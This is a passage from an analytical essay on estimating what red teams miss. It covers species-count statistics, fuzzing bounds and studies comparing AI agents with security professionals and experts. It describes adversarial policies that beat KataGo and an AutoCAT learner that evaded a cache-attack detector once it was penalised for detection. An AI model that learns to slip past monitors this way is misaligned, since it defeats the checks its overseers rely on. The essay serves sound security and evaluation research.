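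Take an invented example in which several testers work separately on one system. They send in 60 reports describing 40 distinct flaws. Of these flaws, 28 turn up once, 8 turn up twice and 4 turn up four times. Write *n* for the number of reports, *f*₁ for the number of flaws that turned up once and *f*₂ for the number that turned up twice. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised during the Second World War, puts the chance that the next report describes a new flaw at about

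*f*₁/*n* = 28/60, or 47%.

If the 60 reports are put in random order, the last one has a 28 in 60 chance of describing a new flaw, because 28 of the reports describe a flaw that no other report mentions. If the testers carry on as before, the sixty-first report should have about the same chance.

This estimate concerns the next report, not the number of flaws left. A 47% chance of something new could mean fifty obscure flaws or five thousand extremely obscure ones. The statistician Anne Chao showed in 1984 how to put a lower limit on the total. Her estimate is the number of flaws found plus *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), which in the example gives

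40 + 28²/(2 × 8) = 40 + 49 = 89.

So the testers have probably found less than half of the flaws. We can roughly estimate the remaining work by assuming that the 49 missing flaws are all equally hard to find. There is a 47% chance that the next report will describe one of them, or a little under 1% for each flaw. The next 60 reports would then reveal about 21 of them, and the testers would need about 250 reports beyond those they already have to find 95% of the 89.

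Chao's formula is a lower limit for a reason that matters here. Say that flaw *i* turns up *λᵢ* times on average in a sample of this size, and that the actual counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events. The expected number of flaws that never turn up, *f*₀, is the sum of e^(−*λᵢ*) over all flaws. The expected *f*₁ is the sum of *λᵢ*e^(−*λᵢ*), and twice the expected *f*₂ is the sum of *λᵢ*²e^(−*λᵢ*). A standard result about sums, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, then guarantees that

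*f*₁² ≤ *f*₀ × 2*f*₂, and so *f*₀ ≥ *f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

The two sides are equal only if every flaw is equally easy to find. Otherwise, more flaws remain than the formula indicates, with no limit to how many more. If the example had a thousand more flaws, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given report, the testers would expect to see 0.06 of them in 60 reports. Their record would almost certainly be the same, so they would still estimate 89 flaws when the true total was over a thousand.

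The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small, because a single clerical decision about whether two reports describe the same flaw can move it by a dozen or more. If two of the 28 single reports had turned out to describe the same flaw, there would be 26 singles and 9 pairs, and the estimate would fall from 89 to about 77. If one of the pairs had turned out to be two separate flaws, the estimate would rise to about 105.

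How the testers organise their work matters even more. A sensible team divides up the system to avoid duplicating work. Each flaw is then found only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 100% however thorough the team has been, and Chao's formula divides by zero. A bounty that pays only the first person to report a flaw has a similar effect, because later finders have little reason to report it. The formulas work only if testers overlap by chance and report everything they find.

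Shared training produces the opposite, more dangerous error. If ten testers have all taken the same course, they will tend to find the same flaws. Sixty reports might describe ten flaws, six times each. Because no flaw turned up only once, both estimates of what remains would be zero. The reports would look the same whether the team had found everything or all its members shared a blind spot. A later comparison of ten professionals gives some idea of how much real testers' findings vary.

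### Counting species in a fuzzer's output

Fuzzers fit the assumptions better than people do, because they generate huge numbers of inputs at random. In 2018, the computer scientist Marcel Böhme proposed treating a fuzzing run as a way of sampling species. Each generated input is a specimen, and its species is a property the fuzzer can observe, such as which parts of the program's code the input causes to run.

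This approach works even if the fuzzer hasn't found a single bug. If 200 species each turned up exactly once in a run of 10 million inputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is 200 in 10 million, or 1 in 50,000. If any input that triggers an undiscovered bug would count as a new species, the chance that the next input triggers such a bug is at most about 1 in 50,000. The owner can keep the fuzzer running until this number is low enough, or until another day of fuzzing costs more than the reduction seems worth.

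The method assumes that a new bug will show up as a new species and that the chance of finding each species stays constant during a run. The first assumption can fail when an input runs through well-tested code with one unusual value that triggers a bug, because the input may still count as a familiar species. The choice of species therefore matters a lot. The second assumption fails for many modern fuzzers, which keep any input that reaches new code and produce variations on it. An estimate based on the whole run can then be too high or too low, and Böhme and others have worked on corrections for this.

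Even a perfect estimate describes only what the same fuzzer would find next. Suppose a program has a serious flaw that appears only when a file's first four bytes match a particular value. A fuzzer that picks these bytes at random has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the flaw with each input. A person or model that reads the code can see the value and trigger the flaw in one attempt. Good fuzzers can get past simple checks like this one, but harder checks pose the same problem.

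### What a clean record can bound

Sometimes a team finds nothing at all, which leaves no repeats to count. Statistics can still provide a bound. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time. Any higher *p* would make the clean record even more surprising. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is where the 0.57% in Kaur's example of 520 harmless answers comes from. (For small *n* the shortcut is too pessimistic. Ten failures give a bound of 26%, not 30%.)

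With 300 independent failed attempts, the bound is 1%. If 30 testers each try ten variations on one idea, and each tester's variations succeed or fail together, the team has made only 30 independent attempts and the bound is about 10%. This example quantifies Schneier's doubt about whether ten people who spend a hundred hours each have done a thousand hours of analysis.

A bound per attempt may also be less reassuring than it sounds. If the true chance of success on each attempt were 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting in at least once. So an owner also has to consider how easily an attacker can try again.

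All of this applies only to attempts like those the team made. Now let a share *w* of the attacker's attempts lie outside the team's search space. The other attempts, a share of 1 − *w*, succeed at most 3/*n* of the time, by the same argument as before. The team has no information about the rest, so in the worst case they all succeed. The bound on the attacker's overall success rate becomes

(1 − *w*)(3/*n*) + *w*.

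With *n* = 300 and *w* = 5%, the bound rises from 1% to 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. The table shows the effect of much more testing.

| Failed attempts | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1% | *w* = 5% | *w* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

Once *w* is larger than 3/*n*, it makes up most of the bound. At *w* = 5%, a hundred times as much testing lowers the bound from 6% to 5%, and further testing can't lower it any more. The team would do far better to spend some of that money on finding out what it doesn't know.

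The formula is deliberately pessimistic because it counts every unfamiliar attempt as a success, and many will fail. If only one in ten works, a *w* of 5% adds half a percentage point, and the bound for 300 attempts falls to about 1.5%. The team has no more evidence about this success rate than about *w*, because it has never made such an attempt.

In this formula, *w* is the share of the attacker's attempts that are unfamiliar, while the knowledge gap is the share of successful attacks that are unfamiliar. The two are equal if familiar and unfamiliar attempts are equally likely to succeed, which stops being true once an owner has fixed what the red team found. On a system that people have tested hard, the knowledge gap can therefore be large even when *w* is small. Suppose 5% of attempts are unfamiliar and one in ten of those works, while only one in a thousand familiar attempts does. The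 unfamiliar attempts then make up about 84% of the successes.

### Why the team cannot measure its own gap

No analysis of the team's record can reveal *w*. The record consists of attempts from inside the search space and their results, so its probability depends only on what happens inside that space. Any given record is equally likely whether *w* is zero or 50%. Someone who thought *w* was probably about 5% before the test should therefore think the same afterwards, whether the team failed 300 times or 30,000 times.

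The owner could ask the team to guess the size of its own gap. In the fault-tree study with the mechanics, however, groups given pruned trees assigned the unlisted causes only 30% to 49% of the share they should have. If a red team underestimated its gap to the same degree, a guess of 5% would correspond to a true value of roughly 10% to 17%, and the bound for 300 clean attempts would be between 11% and 18%. The analogy is loose. Red teamers think about unlisted attacks professionally, which should make them better at it than students with a diagram of a car. But the students only had to think of causes that other people had already written down, which may be easier than anticipating new attacks. The calculation is mainly a reason not to accept a small guess at face value.

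A second team offers better evidence. If team A finds 30 flaws, team B finds 24, and 18 flaws are on both lists, then A found three-quarters of B's flaws. If A also found three-quarters of all the flaws, the total is 40. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next. The method assumes that B is no more likely to find a flaw that A found than any other flaw. Two teams with similar training will break that assumption and underestimate the total. If the system has another 20 flaws that depend on a fact neither team knows, neither team will find them and the estimate will still be 40. Public records of flaws offer some evidence on how often separate finders discover the same ones.

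The six flaws that only B found are more useful than the total. Suppose A would have found two of them with another week of work, while the other four depended on facts nobody on A knew. Then 4 of the 24 flaws B found lay outside A's search space, and A's knowledge gap relative to B is about 17%. This measures *w* directly, but only for an attacker who knows what B knows. To measure the gap for an AI model, the owner would need to replace team B with that model or something with as much knowledge.

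Even then, someone has to decide which of the missed flaws A could have found. A's members are poor judges of this once they have seen B's list. It would be fairer to give A the extra week first and show it the list only afterwards.

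## Controlled tests of models against human experts

Few experiments compare a model with human testers on real attacks. Many more use exam questions, which are little like breaking into a network but test knowledge separately from the patience, tools and access that an attack also requires.

### What models know

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that, in the original tests, people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

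Each question has four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. Someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest can expect to score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On this rough model, the specialists knew 53% of the answers and the outsiders 12%. Looking things up therefore seems to help much less when the question is hard and nobody on the team belongs to the field. GPQA deliberately collected such questions, though, so the result may not hold for more ordinary technical facts.

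The best model scored 39% when GPQA appeared in late 2023. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), leading models passed the specialists' range within roughly a year. The specialists answered questions in their own fields, so a model that beats their score knows more, by this measure, than a panel with one expert for each science. A red team is usually worse off than such a panel, because it isn't told which field an attack will draw on.

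The Virology Capabilities Test is a stricter comparison because it gives each virologist questions from their own specialty. The questions cover laboratory methods and failed experiments, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

The latest scores come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for which the AI developer Reflection tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Reflection used the test's text-only questions and three related tests, for which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio supplied the human scores.

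| Test | Text-only questions | Expert reference score | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

In the last three rows, the reference score is higher than the median or average expert's score. All 13 models scored above the reference on the pathogen and molecular biology tests.

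The all-or-nothing scoring makes the difference look larger than it is. Suppose every virology question had six statements and errors were independent. An expert who judged 77% of the statements correctly would get about 21% of the questions right, and a model that judged 91% correctly would get about 57%. But Reflection counted a refusal on this test as a wrong answer and didn't include closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so the best model available today would probably score higher.

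Experts' scores also depend heavily on the conditions they work under. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a company's diagnostic system that solved at least 80% of 304 difficult published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues. A red team can do both, so the scores of isolated experts probably understate what a team knows.

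*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of subjects, with 2,500 questions from experts around the world. The organisers first put each proposed question to leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate training then gave feedback on the rest, and the organisers and expert reviewers made the final selection.

When the exam came out in January 2025, every leading model scored low. Phan and colleagues saw this as a significant gap between models and the frontier of human expertise. Their filter weakens that conclusion, because models will score low on an exam made only of questions they failed, even if they know more than any one person. The human frontier here is also the combined knowledge of everyone who wrote a question, and each writer could presumably answer only a small part of the exam. The exam is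 better suited to tracking later models, which played no part in the filtering. The scores from its release are little evidence about the models of 2026.

Those early models were also badly overconfident. Their calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, exceeded 70 percentage points for every model. A model that reports 80% confidence and is right 8% of the time has an error of 72 points. An attacker using such a model would have to test its ideas instead of trusting them. Testing is often cheap for software but very expensive for virology.

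### Whether models can use what they know

Someone reading an exam question has a good idea of which facts matter, but an attacker has to work this out alone. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) at the University of Notre Dame tested how far models get beyond recall. They used security tasks ranging from multiple-choice questions to open-ended projects from a university course, and arranged them by Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research with six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating.

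The study covered two small OpenAI models (GPT-5-Mini and the older GPT-4o-Mini), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. All five did well at remembering, understanding and applying, but substantially worse at evaluating and creating. Siddiq and colleagues also catalogued 51 recurring misconceptions in the answers. But most of these models were small or ageing even in December 2025, so the weakness may not apply to the best models. The upper levels of Bloom's taxonomy are also meant to be harder, so some decline would be normal for a student too.

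*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness by dividing a penetration test, a commissioned attempt to break into a system, into stages. With help from five experts, the researchers built 12 vulnerable systems and wrote reference answers for 346 tasks. The nine models, the newest from 2025, averaged only about 0.25 when choosing which weakness to attack next and when writing the exploit. The tool PentestGPT completed 31% of the full attacks when it ran automatically and 39% when a person carried out its steps. Two fully autonomous agents completed 3% and 6%.

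Yang and colleagues report that the models struggled to recognise how weaknesses combine into a chain of attacks. This weakens the argument from breadth, at least for these models.

Newer models still make mistakes, though the most striking result from 2026 is weaker than it sounds. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Codex 5.3, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The study gave each model 150 pieces of code, about half of them vulnerable, and asked whether each had a flaw and of what type. On some samples, every model failed, including specialised ones built by the researchers' own company.

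In the examples they give, models confused weak encryption with a password written into the code, or one kind of faulty permission check with a closely related one. The scoring required the exact category, so a model could notice that something was wrong and still fail. An attacker cares much more about whether the flaw exists than about its category. Other samples were harmless code that every model called vulnerable. The six general models raised false alarms on 15% to 46% of the harmless samples, which would waste an attacker's time but wouldn't hide an attack.

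In a second experiment, Dahiya and colleagues planted 118 flaws in five web applications. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 17 of them with only an instruction to test the applications, 36 when it also had professional security tools, and 83 when it had both the tools and written procedures for testing each type of flaw. For the first two conditions, the abstract gives lower rates for frontier models (4–8% and 10–19%), which don't match the totals in the paper's table.

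The procedures told the agent how to look, but not where the flaws were. The agent could therefore have found many of the flaws it missed at first, so an unaided model's low score does not reliably show what an organised attacker could do with it. The size of the gain is less certain, because the authors wrote both the applications and the procedures, and their company builds competing models. The authors also tried to test Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8, but met repeated refusals over cyber risk.

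In a trial for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan a dangerous virology project. Half had help from Beam and half from Kimi K3, both of which answer the virology questions more than twice as accurately as virologists do. An expert graded the plans, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. This is some reassurance that novices struggle to use the knowledge of a model that knows more than the red team. But the trial was small, one of the people using Kimi K3 did far better than everyone else, and refusals may explain some of the zeros, since Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test.

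Agents have done much better in hacking contests. In a capture-the-flag contest, competitors break into prepared systems to find hidden pieces of text called flags. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that an agent called CAI won one such contest in 2025 with 41 of 45 flags, and that it solved challenges 37% faster than elite human teams. It also says that CAI matched people's speed but not their strategic reasoning. These contests can't reveal much of a knowledge gap, because a person designed each puzzle and knew at least one solution.

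### Ten professionals and an agent on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison so far between agents and people. It used a real network, which contains flaws that nobody planted. Lin and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference.

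The target was the computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices) and real users. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked for at least ten hours of work. Each worked alone with an ordinary student's access. Four had found critical flaws in software with at least half a million users.

The researchers gave the same task to several AI agents, including their own scaffold, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and starts sub-agents to follow up leads, and another module checks that each finding is real before submission. One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout. The other rotated five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

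Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity. The researchers rated how hard the flaw was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*E*), each on a scale from 1 to 10. The difficulty points were

*D* + *E* if the tester exploited the flaw, or *D* − 0.2*E* if the tester only confirmed it.

Severity added 8 points for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. For example, the management controllers on some Dell servers still accepted the factory password. This flaw was critical and had *D* and *E* scores of 3, so exploiting it earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. ARTEMIS also confirmed a critical weakness in the university's name servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, but didn't exploit it. With *D* at 2 and *E* at 8, this earned 2 − 1.6 + 8 = 8.4 points.

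The best professional scored 111.4. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2, ahead of the other nine professionals, and 9 of its 11 submissions were valid. Its rank depends little on the scoring formula, since it would also be second on severity points alone and third on difficulty points or the number of valid findings. The winner had scouted the network before receiving the test machine, which may have widened the gap between first and second place.

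Dahiya and colleagues cite this study as one in which agents found 9 flaws and human testers found 49, but those figures compare one agent with the combined results of ten people. Each professional had between 3 and 13 valid findings.

The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS scored 53.2, ahead of five professionals. The same model, with the same knowledge, scored only 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, two simpler scaffolds. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. On a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They conclude that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge and mainly improves planning and execution on large networks.

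The researchers attribute the difference between the two versions of ARTEMIS to how capable their models were, including gaps in the models' security knowledge. This explanation is less certain, because the better version also had a variety of supervisors, which may have helped it look in more places.

### How much the ten professionals left

The professionals submitted 69 valid findings, which described 49 distinct flaws. Eight people found one of these flaws and six found another, which leaves 55 findings for the other 47 flaws. At most eight of those 47 can have been found more than once, so at least 39 were each found by only one person.

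The methods for estimating undiscovered species suit this experiment quite well. The professionals hadn't divided up the network, so they could overlap by chance, and the flat fee gave them no reason to hide a flaw that someone else might have reported first. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that a similar professional's next valid finding would be new at 39/69, or about 57%. If eight flaws turned up exactly twice, Chao's lower limit on the total is

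49 + 39²/(2 × 8) ≈ 144.

Any other split of the repeats gives a higher number. So ten qualified people, working roughly a hundred hours in total, probably found at most about a third of what people like them could find.

This makes the agent's original findings look less remarkable. Judging by the titles in the paper's appendix, four of the nine valid findings from the mixed-model version match nothing on the professionals' list: the name-server weakness, a smart-lighting controller and a room monitor with unprotected settings, and a file server that someone was using to host malware. Two more may also be new, depending on how closely they match flaws the professionals reported. So between 44% and 67% of the agent's findings were new, compared with about 57% expected from an eleventh professional.

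These numbers are small, but neither they nor the difficulty ratings are evidence that the agent knew things the people didn't. A detection rating of 4 means that public tools or a moderately careful manual search would reveal the flaw, and neither version of ARTEMIS reported anything rated above 4. The highest rating in the study was a 6, for a password that one of the professionals found in a shared folder.

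The ten professionals missed the flaw in the university's file server, even though it required no superhuman knowledge. The reason they missed it made little difference to the university. Anyone who assumed the file servers were safe because the professionals hadn't reported a problem would have been wrong.

### Why each side missed what the other found

The clearest example of a flaw that only agents found was in an older Dell server. Six of the ten professionals had broken into a newer server of the same kind through its web page. The older one used such outdated encryption that modern browsers refused to open its page, and the professionals gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in because they worked from the command line, where the connection still went through. The professionals very probably knew how to do this too, but missed the attack because they didn't spend another few minutes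 trying a familiar tool.

One of the strongest professionals noticed a promising directory server, made a note to investigate it later and never went back. ARTEMIS is less prone to this because it can start a sub-agent as soon as a scan turns up something interesting, and it ran up to eight at once. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional, so its owner could afford to follow up many more leads.

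People did better than ARTEMIS on tasks that involved a graphical interface. Eight professionals took control of Windows computers through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's display on a web page and lets the viewer operate it. ARTEMIS, which handled graphical pages badly, found two minor faults in the same device, reported them and moved on. The GPT-5 version also reported that some default passwords worked, because the server had answered each attempt with a success code, but the server was sending it back to the login page, which a person would have seen immediately. Only 6 of that version's 11 submissions were valid.

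To see whether ARTEMIS could have found the flaws it missed, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four that people had found. The hints had five levels of detail, and the least detailed identified only the machine. The agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each level. The university has since fixed all four flaws.

| Flaw | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Machine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
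| Mail server that let anyone send email in others' names | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Login page that exposed the user database | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Profile page that ran hostile code in a visitor's browser | Found | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| TinyPilot access to Windows computers | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |

The agent succeeded in 7 of the 12 attempts with low to high hints and in 1 of the 8 attempts with less guidance. The pattern is noisy because there was only one attempt per level, and the agent sometimes ran out of time. (The paper's text gives a different result for TinyPilot, with successes under high and medium hints.) When the agent failed with little guidance, it had often found and reported a lesser flaw on the same machine.

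Lin and colleagues conclude that the agent struggled to spot the signs of a flaw but could carry out the attack once it had spotted them. The code reviewers similarly overlooked a type of flaw until someone warned them about it. The mail server result fits this conclusion well, since even a slight hint was enough. The login page result fits less well, because the agent found that flaw only with the most detailed hints, which may have told it something it didn't know.

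The researchers didn't run the reverse trial, in which they would have told the professionals that one of the name servers was worth another look. If most of the professionals had then found the weakness, it would have been clear that they had missed it for lack of effort. That experiment would have been more useful to a red team worried about its own knowledge gap.

The study also had an easy target. Every professional found at least one critical flaw within about ten hours, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. Because factory passwords still worked, neither people nor agents had much reason to try unusual attacks. The results are therefore strong evidence about flaws missed for lack of effort on an ordinary network, but very weak evidence about flaws missed for lack of knowledge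 on a well-defended one.

All the models in the comparison date from 2025, and the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete has grown quickly since. Later studies have mostly compared agents with each other. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score agents on realistic targets, with repeated runs because the same agent can find different flaws each time. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) describes tests of an older agent based on Kimi K2.5 and a newer one based on Claude Opus 4.8, each with and without a memory of what it has already covered. Neither includes professionals working on the same targets, so ARTEMIS remains the best available comparison with people, although it probably understates what current agents can do. Repeating the ARTEMIS study would be more informative on a network that a good red team had already tested and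 its owner had repaired.

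## What machine search found in games, circuits and processors

People had spent years on circuit design, processor security and Go before automated searches found solutions they hadn't listed. In each search, a program generated candidates, tested them and built on those that scored well, without using a language model or a store of general knowledge. For a red team, it matters a lot whether the specialists understood the results once they saw them, or would have dismissed them as the museum's locksmiths would have dismissed the humidifier.

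### Circuits that used effects nobody had planned

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) set out to make a chip distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells that software can rewire. An engineer would normally time the incoming wave with a clock or with components that charge slowly. Thompson provided neither, and allowed only 100 cells, each of which responds within about five billionths of a second. One cycle of the slower tone lasts about 200,000 times as long, and many people thought the task was impossible.

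A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. The program started with 50 random strings, loaded each one into the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone and scored how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. High scorers had more offspring in the next generation, with some mixing of bits between strings and a few random changes. The run lasted 5,000 generations, took two to three weeks and tested roughly 250,000 circuits out of a possible 2^1,800, a number 542 digits long. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit gave a clean, steady output for each tone.

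Only 32 of the 100 cells affected how well the circuit worked. A few of these had no wire carrying their results to the rest of the circuit, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic fields. To use such effects on purpose, a designer would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon on the chip at once. Designers avoid this by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts can interact, so their models leave out any other interactions.

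*Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* describes a later attempt to explain the circuit. The circuit fell silent whenever the input was high, but within 200 billionths of a second of the input dropping, it settled on an output that depended on how long the silence had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. The researchers' best guess was that charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere on the chip, but they couldn't find out where. They did work out how the rest of the circuit amplified this small effect. They also showed, without knowing how the timing worked, that the circuit resets itself in every cycle of the input and so is unlikely to start misbehaving after long use.

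A second experiment produced a radio by accident. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), describe Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors, without capacitors. Ten of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating properly, because they were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. These waves stayed steady for the two milliseconds when the test sampled the output. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and a switch in the "off" position provided the very high resistance the receiver needed.

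The researchers understood the radio fairly well. Its output voltage rose when someone's hand came near, which was one clue to how it worked. The proper oscillators were harder to explain. They changed frequency by up to 30% when Layzell swapped their transistors for nominally identical ones, and a simulation that included all the expected stray capacitance didn't oscillate.

Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because experimenters simulate only the parts of the environment they think are relevant. Someone designing an oscillator has no reason to include the emissions of a nearby computer. The laboratory set-up therefore had an input nobody had considered, and the same kind of oversight leaves side channels open. Arbital describes a hypothetical machine that turns badly designed circuits into a radio to get onto a wireless network. The evolved radio did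 much less. It could only receive, and it scored well because Layzell's formula rewarded any strong output, even noise.

### A guessing game inside the processor

A cache is a small, fast memory in a processor that holds copies of recently used data. Programs share it, so one program's activity changes what it holds, and another program can detect the change by timing its own reads. Processors used caches long before a researcher published a cache-timing attack in 2005, and new kinds of attack were still appearing in 2022. In one case, an analysis tool flagged a leak seven years before anyone published an attack that used it.

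*AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning for this search, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. In each game, a victim program either uses one of a few memory addresses or does nothing, and the learner has to guess which address was used, if any. The learner can read memory and time each read, let the victim run, and make a guess. In some versions it can also clear items from the cache. A correct guess adds one point, a wrong guess subtracts one, and each step subtracts about a hundredth of a point, which favours short attacks. The learner gets no description of the cache and no examples of earlier attacks.

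AutoCAT found working attacks in all 17 simulated set-ups that Luo and colleagues list. It also succeeded in seven set-ups on three real Intel processors, where its guesses were right at least 99% of the time. Intel doesn't publish some details of these processors' caches. A person can take up to 100 hours to work out the rule a cache uses to discard old data, but AutoCAT found attacks within several hours without being told the rule.

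Most of these attacks belonged to known types. Some were shorter than the textbook versions, which often include unnecessary reads because loops are convenient to write. One new attack combined two that other researchers had published in 2020 and 2021. Attacks usually cause extra cache misses (reads that don't find their data in the cache) in the victim program, and some detectors look for them, but the new attack causes no extra cache misses. On four Intel processors, it also carried 22% to 71% more data per second than the 2020 attack. Luo and colleagues measured these speeds by sending a message within a single program, so they don't show how fast the attack could steal data from an unwitting victim.

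Luo and colleagues evidently understood the new attack, since they recognised both published attacks within it, picked out the useful part and adapted it by hand to larger caches. Like the fish-oil hypothesis, the attack combined two published ideas that nobody had put together before. But AutoCAT found the combination by trial and error, without drawing on either paper.

AutoCAT also defeated a protected cache, in which a program can lock its data so that other programs can't push it out. Researchers had earlier concluded from a formal analysis that this design was secure as long as the programs shared no memory, but their simplified model left out the cache's record of which items programs had used recently. The lock doesn't protect that record, and AutoCAT learned to exploit it in about an hour. Human researchers had already reported the attack in a 2020 paper.

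Luo and colleagues then tested a detector trained to recognise the textbook attack. It was 98.8% accurate at separating that attack from normal activity, and it caught 99.7% of textbook attacks and about 72% of those from an ordinary AutoCAT learner. When they penalised the learner for getting caught, the detector caught only 0.3% of its attacks. The accuracy score had measured how well the detector recognised an attack its designers already knew about.

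A later paper, *MACTA*, trains attackers and detectors together because detectors based on expert knowledge may not adapt to new attacks. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025) proposes speeding up searches like AutoCAT's by penalizing moves that achieve nothing.

### A weak player that beat superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none had exploited the weaknesses described here. The team trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network for its output in any position, but had no access to the network's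 internals and could make only ordinary moves.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

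The 3/*n* rule puts the first adversary's success rate below about 0.3% after 1,000 failures. But the researchers trained a new adversary against the repaired version, and it won 1,048 games out of 1,048. The bound was correct only for the first adversary. The second used a completely different strategy, luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

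Looking further ahead helped KataGo only a little. The table shows how the second adversary did against KataGo without the passing rule.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

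People could easily learn the attack. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program run by someone else. The expert won even after giving the program a head start of nine stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

But a strong player who read only a description of the adversary's strategy would probably have had little reason to think it could beat KataGo, because the adversary plays so badly that it loses to amateurs. That player would have known everything necessary about Go but lacked a fact about KataGo, which a few recorded games were enough to reveal. Strictly speaking, the attack may have been unrecognisable until it was demonstrated. Thompson's tone circuit is closer to the air conditioner, because specialists could watch it work and still not know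 why.

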